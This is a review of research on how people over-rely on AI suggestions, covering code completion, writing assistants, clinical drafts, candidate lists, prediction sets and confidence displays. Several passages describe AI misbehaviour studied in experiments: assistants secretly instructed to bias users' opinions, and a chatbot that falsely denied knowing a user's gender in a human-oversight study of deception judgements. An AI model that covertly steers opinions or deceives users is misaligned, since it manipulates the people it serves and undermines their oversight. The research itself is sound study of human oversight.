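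The last two experiments were nearly identical, except that people had to request the advice in one and saw it automatically beside each question in the other. In each experiment, half of the participants earned 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for "I don't know", and they saw a reminder of these terms with every question.

| | "I don't know", no money at stake | Correct, no money at stake | "I don't know", money at stake | Correct, money at stake |
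|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Advice on request** | | | | |
| Without AI | 32% | 28% | 41% | 27% |
| With AI | 2% | 11% | 8% | 16% |
| **Advice shown automatically** | | | | |
| Without AI | 35% | 27% | 39% | 27% |
| With AI | 1% | 7% | 7% | 14% |

With no money at stake and advice on request, people without AI correctly answered about 41% of the questions they attempted, compared with about 11% for people with AI. Besides turning blanks into wrong answers, the advice must have led some participants to give up answers that they knew or could have worked out.

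Money made people somewhat more careful. When advice was available on request, people with money at stake asked for it on 4.53 of the six questions instead of 5.27, and they got more answers right. Money increased "I don't know" answers by a similar amount among people with and without AI, although Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted a smaller increase among those with AI. Under the payment rule, the average person who could request advice would still have lost about 36 cents over the six questions, compared with about 3 cents for a person without AI. Saying "I don't know" six times would have cost nothing. People seem to respond to incentives, as the effort-and-benefit account of overreliance predicts, but the effect here was small compared with the effect of the advice.

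Whether people had to request the advice or got it automatically made little difference, but those who had to ask did so for nearly every question, so both groups saw almost the same amount of advice. With no money at stake, automatic display lowered the share of correct answers from 11% to 7%. If people who didn't ask for advice on a question did as well on it as people without AI, we would expect showing everyone all the advice to lower the figure to about 8%, so extra exposure could explain most of the gap. These were separate experiments with different participants, so we shouldn't make much of a difference of a point or two. Still, the results suggest that people treat advice in much the same way once they have seen it, whether or not they asked for it.

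The film questions were an extreme case because the advice was almost always wrong and most participants had little knowledge to check it against. The shop's programmer knows the shipping rule or can look it up. Nobody has tested whether "I don't know" answers disappear to the same degree when the advice is usually right. They may well, since people would then have better reason to rely on the advice.

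### Grey text in a code editor

People ask for advice far less often in ordinary work than they did in the film experiments, so showing it unasked can greatly increase how much of it they see. *Exploring 50 user interfaces for AI code suggestions* describes how Henley and his colleagues redesigned the suggestions in Visual Studio, Microsoft's programming tool. In the baseline design, developers had to click a lightbulb icon beside a line of code to see a suggestion. The team sketched about 50 alternatives and tested 19 of them in seven lab studies with 61 developers. The developers did small tasks, such as adding a property, and the team didn't tell them about the AI tool beforehand.

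Grey text works well for new code because the suggestion fills an empty space. It works less well for changes to an existing line, because the developer also needs to see what would be removed. For these cases the team tried crossing out the old code, putting the old and new versions side by side, and marking the changes within the line (a "diff"). If an assistant suggested replacing `>=` with `>` in the shipping rule, a diff would mark only the deleted `=`.

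The team released two designs. Showing new code as grey text raised use of the feature to 3.5 times its previous level. Showing single-line changes as a diff raised the number of accepted suggestions by 176% and the number of users by 29%, so the average user accepted about 2.1 times as many suggestions as before.

Developers noticed and used the suggestions more, but these figures don't measure how many wrong ones they caught. Suppose 10% of suggestions are flawed and developers catch 40% of the flawed ones. If they see 350 suggestions instead of 100 and check them just as well, the number of errors that get into the code rises from 6 to 21. They also see 315 correct suggestions instead of 90, so the change may still be worthwhile.

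The safest-looking alternative is to generate suggestions only when somebody asks. *Who Owns the Text?* (2026) recommends this for writing tools because unrequested suggestions interrupt people and make them feel managed. It acknowledges that people then miss some useful suggestions and have to remember that help is available. *Towards Cognitive Process-Aware Proactive Writing Support* (2026), however, raises the possibility that people feel invested in a result after putting effort into a prompt, while an unrequested suggestion takes them no effort and is easy to discard.

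The film experiments don't support that hypothesis, because people were no better at resisting wrong advice that appeared automatically. But they aren't a strong test of it, because participants requested advice with a click, which takes much less effort than writing and revising a prompt.

### When there is only one suggestion

People who see a single suggestion tend to ask themselves whether they agree with it rather than what they would have said. Bhat and colleagues interviewed 19 people who had just written a short opinion piece about social media with an inline assistant, which the researchers had secretly instructed to favour one side. They replayed each session, pausing at key moments to ask what the writer had been thinking.

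Many writers accepted suggestions that they broadly agreed with, or that simply didn't contradict what they planned to say, and several took good prose as a sign of expertise. One said that suggestions were "more like a default". Another read the first few in full, then began pressing Tab before reaching the end of the sentence. The writers still felt in control because they could always go back and change the text.

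Bhat and colleagues also analysed logs from an earlier experiment on the same question, in which more than 1,500 people wrote about whether social media is good for society. Waldron (2023) reported in *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* that people with a biased assistant were twice as likely to write a paragraph agreeing with it as people who wrote without AI. The new analysis covers 1,291 sessions from that experiment, 462 of them without AI.

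On average, about 31% of the text in the AI-assisted essays came from the assistant, but writing time fell by only about 7.5%, from 269 seconds to roughly 249. Reading suggestions probably took up much of the time that writers saved by typing less. Suggestions were on the screen for about 110 seconds per session. If the same rule had shown suggestions to the group without AI, the suggestions would have been on the screen for only 72 seconds, during people's natural pauses. The difference of around 40 seconds is a rough minimum for how long people spent considering suggestions. So writers did look at what they were accepting, unlike the pilots in Skitka's simulator who never checked the gauges, but they judged it by whether they could agree with it.

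Suggestions also affected what people wrote about. People who saw at least one suggestion on a topic, such as loneliness or online bullying, had 3.97 times the odds of writing about it. If 20% of people would otherwise have mentioned a topic, that increase would bring the share to about 50%. The odds were still 1.65 times as high when the researchers counted only words that people had typed themselves.

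Some of this link probably runs the other way, because the assistant based its suggestions on what the person had written so far. Somebody who had already started writing about loneliness would get more suggestions about loneliness. The comparison between the two versions of the assistant is stronger evidence, because the original experimenters assigned them at random. People with the critical version wrote more about addiction and bullying, and people with the favourable version wrote more about connecting with others around the world.

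An inline suggestion can also change what people think. Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues tested this in two experiments with 2,582 participants (*Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues*, *Science Advances*, 2026). According to Dolan (*AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, 2026), 1,485 people in the first experiment wrote a short essay on standardised testing in education. One group wrote unaided. Another saw suggestions of about 24 words that favoured testing and could accept them with Tab. A third read the assistant's arguments as a list first, then wrote without suggestions.

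People with the biased autocomplete ended up nearly half a point closer to the assistant's position, on a five-point scale, than those who wrote unaided. A list of the arguments had a weaker effect, so the arguments alone don't account for the shift. Something about seeing them while writing made them more persuasive, possibly the repetition, the timing or the act of writing alongside them, but we can't tell which from this experiment.

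About 30% of the people with autocomplete accepted no suggested words, and their attitudes shifted too. Because they chose not to accept any, comparing them with the unaided group is less reliable than the main comparison. But if the effect is real, it would not appear in an acceptance log, which would record these people as having rejected every suggestion.

The second experiment measured the opinions of 1,097 people weeks before having them write about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. Their attitudes again moved towards the assistant's. Warning them about the bias beforehand or telling them afterwards did not reduce the shift. The pilots in Skitka's study had also ignored the word "Verify" on their displays. Most participants thought the assistant was balanced and hadn't influenced them.

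These experiments don't measure a catch rate, because there is no right answer on whether social media is good for society. The assistants were also far more one-sided than a commercial product is likely to be, and the attitude experiments followed people only for a short time. But in factual work too, a suggestion can steer people who never accept it. A programmer who rejects `total > 50` and types the rule from scratch may still write a strict "greater than" because they have just read one.

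Bhat and colleagues recommend showing suggestions inline only when the writer's direction is already clear, so that they help complete a thought the writer already has. They would put suggestions that could change the topic or the argument in a sidebar and show them less often. This seems sensible, but they haven't tested it. Writers in these experiments also never saw a second suggestion that disagreed with the first, so we can't tell from the results how much of the effect comes from showing only one.

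### Work that is already filled in

A study of medical records helps separate the effect of having one suggestion from the effect of finding the work already done. In *Assessing the Impact of Automated Suggestions on Decision Making*, Levy, Agrawal and colleagues (2021) asked 18 clinicians to annotate doctors' notes so that researchers could search them. The clinicians first marked each medical term, then matched it to one of more than 400,000 standard concepts. Matching is hard because a term like "MS" can mean multiple sclerosis, mitral stenosis, mental status or medical student.

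In the first stage, clinicians marked the terms themselves, and some then saw a list of ten possible labels. The list made few of them complacent. When the algorithm had failed to find the right label, they searched for a better one more than 80% of the time. When the researchers deliberately removed a label that the algorithm would normally have found, the clinicians searched 73% of the time and both marked and labelled the term correctly in only 53% of cases, compared with 76% for clinicians in the other groups. The clinicians who saw the list seem to have learned where the system tended to fail and been less careful where it usually did well.

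In the second stage, most of the clinicians opened notes in which the system had already marked many of the terms and filled in one label for each, which they could accept with a single click. Clinicians accepted more than 99% of the correct suggestions, and the median clinician accepted 17% of the suggestions that marked the right term but gave it the wrong label. That 83% catch rate is high by the standards of this field, and Levy and colleagues concluded that suggesting labels does little harm whether the interface shows ten or one. But individuals varied widely. One clinician accepted 8% of the wrong labels and another accepted 58%, and neither rate had much to do with how good the clinician was at the task.

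The wrong labels that clinicians accepted tended to sound right. For a patient with a persistent cough, the system suggested "persistence", a concept meaning mental perseverance, and ten clinicians accepted it. A button beside the label would have shown them the definition.

The clinicians did worse when the system had marked something that wasn't a medical term. Those who saw such marks kept an average of 33% of them, including the word "sister" and a phrase that ran across two sentences. Nobody in the other groups marked either one, so these errors got into the notes only because the system's marks stayed unless a clinician removed them.

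Pre-filled work also made people less likely to add what the system had missed. The median clinician with pre-filled notes marked 58% of the terms the system had left unmarked, compared with 74% for the median clinician with clean notes. Only three clinicians had clean notes, but each person's own record shows the same pattern. Between the first stage and the second, clinicians given pre-filled notes marked 12% fewer of these terms on average, while those with clean notes marked 4% more. The clinicians with pre-filled notes didn't notice the change, and in the exit survey all of them said the marks had made the remaining terms easier to find. One whose share had dropped from 63% to 37% wrote that they had made sure to double-check for unmarked parts.

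These are the omission errors of the cockpit studies, and a catch rate doesn't count them because there is no flawed suggestion to catch. A team testing pre-filled work should measure a third rate, the share of missing items that people add themselves. It should also measure the overall result. Clinicians with pre-filled notes still found slightly more terms in total than those without, because the system found many easy ones that people overlook.

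The time savings were also small. Clinicians chose a label in about five seconds when the pre-filled one was correct, compared with seven when they started from scratch. When the pre-filled label was wrong, they took about five seconds longer than people starting from scratch. Levy and colleagues suggest marking the terms but leaving the labels blank, which would keep people involved in choosing labels. This change probably wouldn't help with terms the system fails to mark.

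### Drafted messages to patients

AI systems now pre-fill doctors' replies to patients with a draft that the doctor edits before sending. In April 2025, Biro and colleagues published a simulation in *npj Digital Medicine* in which primary-care doctors worked through such drafts, some of which contained errors. All but one of the doctors sent at least one reply with an error, according to Medical Economics, a trade magazine for doctors. According to the summary in PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, they missed two thirds of the flawed drafts on average.

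This is far below the 83% for wrong labels in the annotation study, even though both groups had medical training. The tasks differ in many ways, but one likely reason is that a wrong label appears on the screen next to the term it is supposed to match, while a drafted message can read well and still leave out a warning the patient needed. The doctor has to think of the warning to notice that it is missing.

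The doctors sent between 35% and 45% of the flawed drafts without any edits, according to epocrates, a clinical reference service. Since they missed the errors in about two thirds of the flawed drafts, they must have edited roughly a quarter and left the error in. A hospital that assumed every edited draft had been checked would overestimate how well its doctors were reviewing drafts. Asking the doctors would not correct this, because 75% of them considered the drafts safe.

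Flawed drafts may be rarer in practice than in a simulation. Researchers at Mass General Brigham, an American hospital group, judged 58% of drafts written by GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, fit to send without editing and 7% unsafe if nobody edited them. If doctors caught a third of the unsafe ones, between four and five unsafe drafts out of every 100 drafts written would still reach patients. The true number could be higher, since people tend to miss more errors when errors are rare. It could be lower if the unsafe drafts were easier to spot than the errors in the simulation.

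More recently, Patient Care's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies May Increase Primary Care Clinician Editing* (2026) described a Dartmouth-led analysis of more than 146,000 conversations between patients and primary-care practices. The analysis suggests that AI drafts often missed the clinical context and needed changes, and in some cases could add to doctors' work instead of reducing it. Obvious gaps at least give the doctor a reason to read a draft closely. The greater risk is a draft that needs only small wording changes, because a doctor can make those and send the message without checking the medical advice.

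## Showing several candidates

Listing `total > 50`, `total >= 50` and `total > 49` together draws attention to the boundary in the shipping rule, but the programmer still has to choose correctly. An order of $49.50 would ship free under `total > 49` but not under `total >= 50`, although the two conditions look equivalent.

Choosing from a list can be more accurate than always accepting the top candidate only if people recognise a right answer further down when the top candidate is wrong. Suppose that in every 100 tasks, the top candidate is right in 65, only a lower candidate is right in 15, and no candidate is right in 20. If people find the right answer in 15% of the tasks where only a lower candidate is right, they gain 2.25 right answers. If they also reject a right top candidate 10% of the time, they lose 6.5. Their accuracy is then about 61%, compared with 65% if they had always accepted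 the top candidate.

In general, people who choose from a list score

$\text{accuracy} = L(1-a) + (K-L)f$

where $L$ is how often the leader is right, $K$ is how often the list contains a right answer (its coverage), $a$ is how often people abandon a right leader, and $f$ is how often they find the right answer when only another candidate has it. The list beats its leader when

$\dfrac{f}{a} > \dfrac{L}{K-L}$

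In the example, the right-hand side is 65/15, or about 4.3, so people who abandon 10% of right leaders must find the right alternative more than 43% of the time. Longer lists raise $K$ but also add wrong answers to choose from. Better models make the condition harder to meet. If the leader is right 90% of the time and the list contains a right answer 95% of the time, people must be 18 times as likely to find a right alternative as to abandon a right leader.

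This calculation compares using the list with accepting every leader. But people who see only the leader sometimes reject it, so a fair trial would give one group the list and another the leader alone. It should count a catch only when the final answer is right, since people can swap one wrong candidate for another. It should also let people write their own answer, since a list may discourage them from doing so in the 20 tasks where every candidate is wrong.

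### Candidates for judging AI behaviour

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, tested candidates on the kind of judgement people make when overseeing AI systems. They collected 35,613 judgements from 416 paid online raters on 3,957 items from eight datasets. On some items, raters decided whether a chatbot's last message was deceptive, whether a household robot should carry out a plan or refuse it, or which of two replies a user had preferred. Others required a fact that takes several web searches to establish.

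Three raters judged each item in each condition, and their most common answer counted as the committee's. Without help, committees were right on 62.5% of items, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, a model from Anthropic, was right on 65.3%. The committee alone was right on 12.7% of items and Sonnet alone on 15.5%, so someone who always knew which of the two to believe would have scored 78.0%.

Shi and colleagues tried two ways of helping raters. In one, "Top-N assistance", Sonnet wrote up to three candidate answers, each with a short reason. The software merged duplicates, shuffled the candidates and hid Sonnet's confidence in them, because a ranking or a score can push people towards the top candidate.

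In the other method, iterative subtask delegation, Google's Gemini 3 Flash split each item into smaller questions and answered each one several times. If its answers to a question mostly agreed, the rater saw that answer filled in and could edit it; otherwise, the rater answered the question. Gemini then either split up whatever remained unresolved or combined the answers into a final response for the rater to review.

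| | Candidates from Sonnet | Subtasks from Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Committee accuracy on all items | 62.5% → 61.7% | 62.5% → 64.5% |
| On items the model got wrong | 36.7% → 20.6% | 36.2% → 21.8% |
| On items the model got right | up 7.3 points | up 11.5 points |

Showing several candidates had two effects that almost cancel out. Accuracy fell by 16.1 points on the 34.7% of items that Sonnet got wrong, which lowered overall accuracy by 5.6 points, but it rose by 7.3 points on the rest, which raised overall accuracy by 4.8. A team that looked only at overall accuracy would conclude that candidates made hardly any difference, although committees corrected far fewer of Sonnet's errors.

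People became readier to agree with the model, and the committees' answers also became a poorer guide to when Sonnet was right. If we count every wrong answer on an item that Sonnet got wrong as agreement with Sonnet, $d'$ falls from about 0.4 to about 0.2. This estimate is rough because some items have several possible wrong answers.

In these results, the model counts as right or wrong based on an answer it gave separately, which may differ from what the raters saw. We can get closer to a catch rate by looking at the lists themselves. When Sonnet's top candidate was wrong and another candidate was right, raters who picked from the list chose the right one only 11% of the time on the deception questions and 16% on the questions about preferred replies.

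Those figures are remarkably low, because both kinds of question have only two possible answers and random guessing would be right half the time. The items were probably misleading already, since unassisted committees also did worse than chance on items that Sonnet got wrong. But the candidates seem to have made things worse, and the reasons attached to them are a likely cause. Listing both answers to a yes-or-no question gives the rater a case for each side without improving coverage, and the model writes a better case for the side it favours.

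In one example from Shi and colleagues, a user asked a chatbot which statement about eating disorders matched their demographic group, and it answered as if the user were male. When the user asked about this, the chatbot said it had no information about their gender. All three unassisted raters correctly called this deceptive. Sonnet's top-ranked candidate said flatly that the chatbot had been truthful, while its other candidate began by saying that "one could argue" the opposite. Two of the three raters who saw these candidates chose the wrong one. Shuffling the list hid the ranking, but the wording still showed which answer Sonnet had ranked first.

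Showing candidates lowered committee accuracy by 26.3 points on the questions that required web searches, and the list itself was probably the cause. Sonnet wrote the candidates without web access, so the right answer may often have been missing, and raters who saw three plausible names had less reason to look for a fourth. Expertise may protect people from this, since the clinicians Levy and colleagues studied usually kept searching when the right label wasn't on the list.

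Candidates helped most where the model's knowledge far exceeded the raters'. On questions about when law or medicine calls for treating groups of people differently, candidates and subtasks each raised accuracy by more than 30 points. On household plans, raters with either kind of help approved more safe plans but missed more unsafe ones. Accuracy on detailed unsafe plans fell from 89.7% to 81.2% with candidates and to 84.9% with subtasks. This makes both methods a poor choice for household plans if a missed hazard does far more harm than a needless refusal.

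The subtask method was meant to give people the parts that the model found hard, but it often left them nothing to do. On questions about different cultures, Gemini filled in 96% of the answers, and in 86.5% of sessions there were no blanks at all. Splitting up a task can also produce new errors. One question asked for a Danish film director born a certain number of years after two other people. Gemini's own final answer was right, but the interface showed only the steps. Each of three raters started from a different pre-filled fact and ended up with a different wrong director. (Only one of the three unassisted raters got it right, so the question was hard anyway.)

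Shi and colleagues ran these conditions as separate studies in July and August 2026, and their records don't show that participants were randomly assigned. Some groups were also small. Only 11 people judged all the household plans without help, and 21 judged them with candidates. The unassisted raters may have been more skilled, which makes overall accuracy hard to interpret. But more skilled raters should do better on every kind of item, and the unassisted raters did better only where the model was wrong, so a difference in skill can't easily explain the main pattern. Each method used a different model, so we can't tell from the results which method is better.

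### Choosing between the person's answer and the model's

When two sources fail on different items, a system can also collect both answers and then decide which to keep. Shi and colleagues call this routing. One of their rules kept whichever answer came with more confidence. Another switched to the person whenever the model's confidence fell below a set level. A third used past results to estimate how likely the person and the model each were to be right.

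They tested 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure, adjustment and pairing of people with a model. Even when they picked the best rule for each combination in hindsight, routing did 0.3 points worse on average than relying on the better of the two sources. But when they pooled all 3,163 held-out items, choosing between Sonnet and unassisted committees by how consistent each side's answers were raised accuracy from Sonnet's 67.0% to 67.9%. Perfect routing would have reached 79.1%.

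Routing fails mainly because models can be confidently wrong. On 39 unsafe household plans, Sonnet gave the same wrong answer every time, so the consistency rule kept that answer even though the committee had the right one. Some rules hardly used people, and with Gemini, the rule based on past results chose the model for every item. Shi and colleagues also had a language model read each question and guess whether a person or an AI system would answer it better. This method scored about 15 points below perfect routing.

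People are less useful as a second opinion when they have already seen the model's candidates. Under the consistency rule, Sonnet paired with committees that had seen its candidates scored 67.4%, half a point less than Sonnet paired with unassisted committees. In one deception item, a trading agent bought shares after insider tips and mentioned the tips in its report to its manager. Sonnet wrongly labeled the report deceptive, but its confidence was low enough that a router would have passed the item to people. The unassisted raters all got it right, while the raters who had seen Sonnet's candidates all got it wrong and reported less confidence. They seem to have had doubts but followed the model anyway.

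### Lists that supply ideas

Research on writing is more favourable to showing several candidates. In *The Impact of Multiple Parallel Phrase Suggestions on Email Input* (Buschek, Zürn and Eiband, 2021), 156 people wrote emails with zero, one, three or six suggestions shown at a time. More suggestions helped people more with what to say but made writing less efficient, and people writing in a second language benefited more than native speakers. In a pilot with 30 people, choosing a suggestion took over four seconds on average, and 12 said unprompted that the suggestions had given them ideas.

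In *Choice Over Control*, Dang, Goller and colleagues (2023) compared one inline suggestion with a list of three. Their 129 participants each wrote five short texts, and some versions of the editor also let them type instructions, such as a request for a topic or a fact. Participants preferred choosing from the list both to getting a single suggestion and to writing instructions, which took effort. They also accepted suggestions more often from the list, though the difference was smaller when they could give instructions.

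Neither experiment planted errors, so neither can show whether lists help people catch them. We would also expect a longer list to have a higher acceptance rate, because it is more likely to include something that fits. And writing an email meets the two conditions for a useful list almost automatically. Many different phrases would do, so the list usually contains a good one. The writer recognises it because the writer decides what the email should say, whereas a programmer's opinion doesn't determine whether a shipping rule is correct.

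The two purposes also need different lists. The email tool showed the phrases that its language model rated most likely, without ensuring that they differed. Buschek and colleagues contrast this with Google's Smart Reply, which is designed to offer both a positive and a negative reply. Three similar suggestions do no harm when someone is writing an email, but suggestions for a line of code must differ for the list to help expose an error.

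Showing several candidates is promising for code, because a programmer can test each one instead of judging by eye. GitHub Copilot can list up to ten solutions to a problem. Among about 17,000 of its solutions to 2,025 practice problems, later solutions were no less likely to be right than earlier ones, and the first was less likely to be right than the others. For common problems, checking four or five was generally enough. Reading all ten was the only way to be sure of finding a right solution if there was one, but it was usually not worth the effort, and new or difficult problems often had no right solution in the list. These results show only whether and where right solutions appeared, since no programmers chose from the lists. They suggest that an interface that shows only the first solution will sometimes hide a better one.

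### Lists that grow when the model is unsure

A weakness of fixed-length lists is that they show the same number of candidates whether the model's confidence is high or low. Conformal prediction, a statistical method, lets the length vary. The designer chooses a coverage level, such as 90%, and the method builds lists, called prediction sets, that contain the right answer at least that often.

*Conformal Set-based Human-AI Complementarity with Multiple Experts* (2025) gives the standard recipe, which starts with examples whose right answers are known. Suppose a team has 99 labelled photographs and a model that gives each possible label a probability. For each photograph, the team computes a score,

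$s = 1 - \text{probability the model gives to the right label}$

so a high score means that the model did badly. The team then sorts the scores from low to high and takes the one at position $(99+1) \times 0.90$, which is the 90th. Say it is 0.80. For every new photograph, the set includes each label whose score would be no higher than 0.80, which means each label with a probability of at least 0.20.

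If the model gives "bottle" 0.95 for a new photograph, the set contains only "bottle". If it gives "candle" 0.45, "bottle" 0.35 and every other label less than 0.20, the set contains both "candle" and "bottle". The method works with any model, even one whose probabilities are poor, but a poor model produces longer sets. Higher coverage also makes sets longer, which *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI* (2025) describes as hedging.

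The guarantee depends on new cases resembling the labelled examples, and it holds only on average, so sets may miss the right answer more often for some kinds of cases. The method also needs a fixed list of possible answers, so it suits a diagnosis better than a paragraph of text.

When people choose from a set of labels, their accuracy can't exceed the coverage, which is how often the set contains the right label. *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (2025) simulates two extreme users. One picks the right label whenever the set contains it, so their accuracy equals the coverage, while the other picks from the set at random. Real people fall somewhere between the two, and three large experiments give an idea of where.

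Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, randomly assigned 450 people to one of three tasks, with either no help, the model's top three labels, or a prediction set. The tasks were naming an object in a photograph shown for 0.22 seconds, picking the emotion in an online comment, and saying what kind of thing a name referred to. The researchers matched the coverage of the two kinds of list and told participants that coverage.

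Prediction sets improved accuracy in all three tasks, by 0.4 to 0.7 standard deviations over the fixed lists and by 0.8 to 1.0 over no help. The sets contained about two labels on average but helped most when they contained just one, so much of the benefit came from showing only one candidate when the model's confidence was high. People also seemed to understand how far to trust the sets. In the emotion task, they chose a label from the set 92% of the time, which matched the stated coverage.

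This is good evidence that sets improve accuracy, but it doesn't show that people catch more errors. When the model's confidence is high enough for a set to contain only one label, that label is usually right, so the gains may have come mostly from people agreeing with right answers, as they did in the experiment on judging AI behaviour. When the model was especially bad at recognising an object, such as a bandage or a battery, people with sets tended to do worse on it than people without help.

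In the emotion task, people were also less accurate than the model's first choice. They scored 59.1% with prediction sets and 55.4% with the fixed lists, while the model's first choice was right 67.2% of the time. Participants couldn't follow that choice because Cresswell and colleagues didn't show which label the model ranked first. Hiding the ranking is meant to prevent blind deference, but here, always following the first choice would have raised accuracy by eight points over prediction sets. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) makes the related theoretical point that the best way for a person to use a prediction set is not well defined.

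*Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to measuring whether people catch errors. The study's 600 participants labeled photographs, choosing from 1,000 possible labels. They worked with no predictions, the model's top prediction, its top ten, or a prediction set, and could always search for a label that wasn't on the screen. Many of the photographs had heavy blur, snow or frost added, which made the model much less accurate.

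The table shows the results for altered photographs that were hard for the model, split by how long the prediction sets were.

| What people saw | Right label shown (sets of about 30) | People correct | Right label shown (sets of about 91) | People correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No predictions | – | 23.6% | – | 52.2% |
| Top prediction | 0% | 16.9% | 10% | 40.9% |
| Top ten | 60% | 36.3% | 20% | 30.1% |
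| Prediction set | 90% | 45.1% | 90% | 51.1% |

For the photographs with sets of about 30 labels, the top prediction was always wrong, so the percentage of people who were correct is also the catch rate for that prediction. It was 16.9% when people saw only the top prediction and 45.1% when they saw the set. This is the clearest evidence in these experiments that candidates can help people catch errors, though it rests on only ten photographs. Photographs are also a favourable case, because people can check a label such as "bottle opener" against the picture, and they have no such simple way to check whether a chatbot is being deceptive.

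For the photographs with the longest sets, the top ten labels included the right one only 20% of the time. People who saw those ten labels did far worse than people who saw none, and worse than people who saw a single prediction that was nearly always wrong. The lists may have kept people from looking elsewhere. Among people who saw a single prediction, 60% used the map of related labels to find a better match, compared with fewer than 30% of those who saw ten labels or a set.

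People often overlooked the right label even when it was on the screen. When they answered wrongly on unaltered photographs, the right label had been in the prediction set 60% of the time and in the top ten 80% of the time. When the model was reliable, people did worse with extra candidates. On altered photographs that were still easy for the model, they scored 89.6% with its top prediction, 85.7% with the top ten and 79.5% with a prediction set.

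If people lose accuracy by looking in the wrong places, a designer could restrict them to the list. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, tested this with 2,751 people who sorted pictures into 16 categories. The strict version required people to choose a label from the prediction set, while the lenient version also let them click "Other" and pick any label. The strict version gave higher accuracy at every competitive setting for coverage.

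People using the strict version are always wrong when the right label is missing from the set, so "Other" can't lower accuracy in those cases. The lenient version must therefore have lost accuracy when the right label was there. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez also found that people chose better from smaller sets, as long as the pictures weren't too easy. The coverage setting must therefore balance the risk of leaving out the right label against the risk of including too many wrong ones. They developed a method for finding the best setting by trying several on real users.

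The strict version makes sense if all errors are equally harmful and the only goal is to have fewer of them. It is a poor choice for the shipping rule because if all three candidates charge shipping on an order of exactly 50 dollars, a programmer who can only pick one of them can't fix the error, even after noticing it.

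## Showing the system's confidence

A prediction set shows the model's uncertainty indirectly, through its length, but an interface can also show it directly. A number, such as "62%" beside the shipping rule, gives one confidence level for the whole suggestion, while a colour usually reduces it to two or three levels. A verbal hedge, such as "I'm not sure, but", is vaguer, though it also works in speech. Highlighting can mark only the uncertain parts of a suggestion, such as the `>` in `total > 50`.

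A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives each a probability, which the interface can display as a measure of confidence. Developers can also ask the model how confident it is, or have it answer the same question several times and see how often the answers match. None of these methods directly measures whether an answer is right.

### Calibrated scores that find no errors

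A confidence score is calibrated if, for example, suggestions that score 80% are right 80% of the time. A calibrated score can still be useless for finding errors. Suppose the shop's assistant suggests five lines of code, only the shipping rule is wrong, and the team compares two ways of scoring the lines.

| Suggested line | Correct? | Score A | Score B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member discount | Yes | 80% | 99% |
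| Sales tax | Yes | 80% | 99% |
| Free shipping | No | 80% | 90% |
| Gift card balance | Yes | 80% | 99% |
| Refund deadline | Yes | 80% | 99% |

Score A is perfectly calibrated because four of the five lines are right, but it doesn't show which line to check. Score B is badly overconfident about the shipping rule, but a programmer who checks only the lowest-scoring line will find the error.

The usual measure of calibration, expected calibration error, groups suggestions by score and averages the gap between score and accuracy:

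$\text{ECE} = \sum_g \dfrac{n_g}{n}\,\lvert \text{accuracy}_g - \text{score}_g \rvert$

Here $n_g$ is the number of suggestions in group $g$ and $n$ is the total. The error is 0 for Score A and $0.8 \times 0.01 + 0.2 \times 0.90$, or about 0.19, for Score B. Discrimination needs a separate measure, such as the chance that a randomly chosen correct suggestion scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. That chance is 50% for Score A and 100% for Score B.

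Calibration is also the easier of the two to fix. If lines that score 90% are often wrong, the team can relabel them with a lower number. Relabelling can't fix Score A, because it is the same for every line.

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) used past results to adjust the stated confidence of GPT-5-mini, an OpenAI model, to match its accuracy. The adjusted scores were still spread similarly over right and wrong answers. Routing items by confidence gave 69.3% accuracy, compared with 68.9% for the model alone.

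### Highlighting doubtful code

Highlighting can save a programmer from rereading a whole block of code if it marks the right places. In *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023) compared two ways of choosing what to highlight. Thirty programmers at a technology company each did three short Python tasks, starting from faulty code written by Codex, an early OpenAI model. They did one task without highlights, one with highlights on tokens to which Codex had assigned a low probability, and one with highlights on tokens that programmers were likely to edit.

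To find the tokens in the last group, the researchers had asked nine other programmers to fix the same code, with six working on each task. They highlighted every token that at least four of the six had changed. Each method highlighted roughly 200 characters of code across the three tasks.

| | No highlights | Improbable tokens | Tokens programmers often edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time (10-minute limit) | 9.28 min | 9.58 min | 8.61 min |
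| Unit tests passed | 38.3% | 30.0% | 50.0% |
| Characters added | 149 | 122 | 92 |
| Highlighted tokens that people changed | – | 26% | 65% |
| Same tokens changed without highlights | – | 23% | 46% |

Programmers were significantly faster with highlights on often-edited tokens than with highlights on improbable ones. They were also faster than without highlights, but that difference was only marginally significant. The time limit probably hid part of it, since 70% of participants ran out of time without highlights and 44% did with the edit-based ones. Programmers also added fewer characters with edit-based highlights than without any. The differences in unit tests passed could be due to chance, so the experiment shows faster and more targeted editing but not clearly better code.

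Highlighting improbable tokens was a poor way to flag errors because a model can spread probability across several good options. A new variable can have many reasonable names, for example, so each gets a low probability even though any of them would work. In one task, the highlights fell on correct words such as `class` and `return` and missed the stray "0" that made the output wrong. One participant called the highlights "noise" and ignored them.

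The edit-based highlights had a great advantage because they came from people who had already fixed the same code. A product would have to predict edits to code that nobody has seen before. Coding assistants record how people edit their suggestions, so Vasconcelos and colleagues think developers could train a model to make these predictions. But the model would learn only from errors that programmers notice, so if most of them overlook a missing equals sign, it would be trained to treat that line as correct.

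### Highlighting doubtful facts

Highlighting has worked better in AI search. In *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) asked people to choose the car with more cargo space relative to its length. In their first experiment, 90 people used either an ordinary search engine or a language model. People using the model took half as long, and both groups did well on four easy comparisons. On a fifth, where the model tended to give the wrong cargo space, 93% of the search engine group chose correctly, compared with 47% of the model group.

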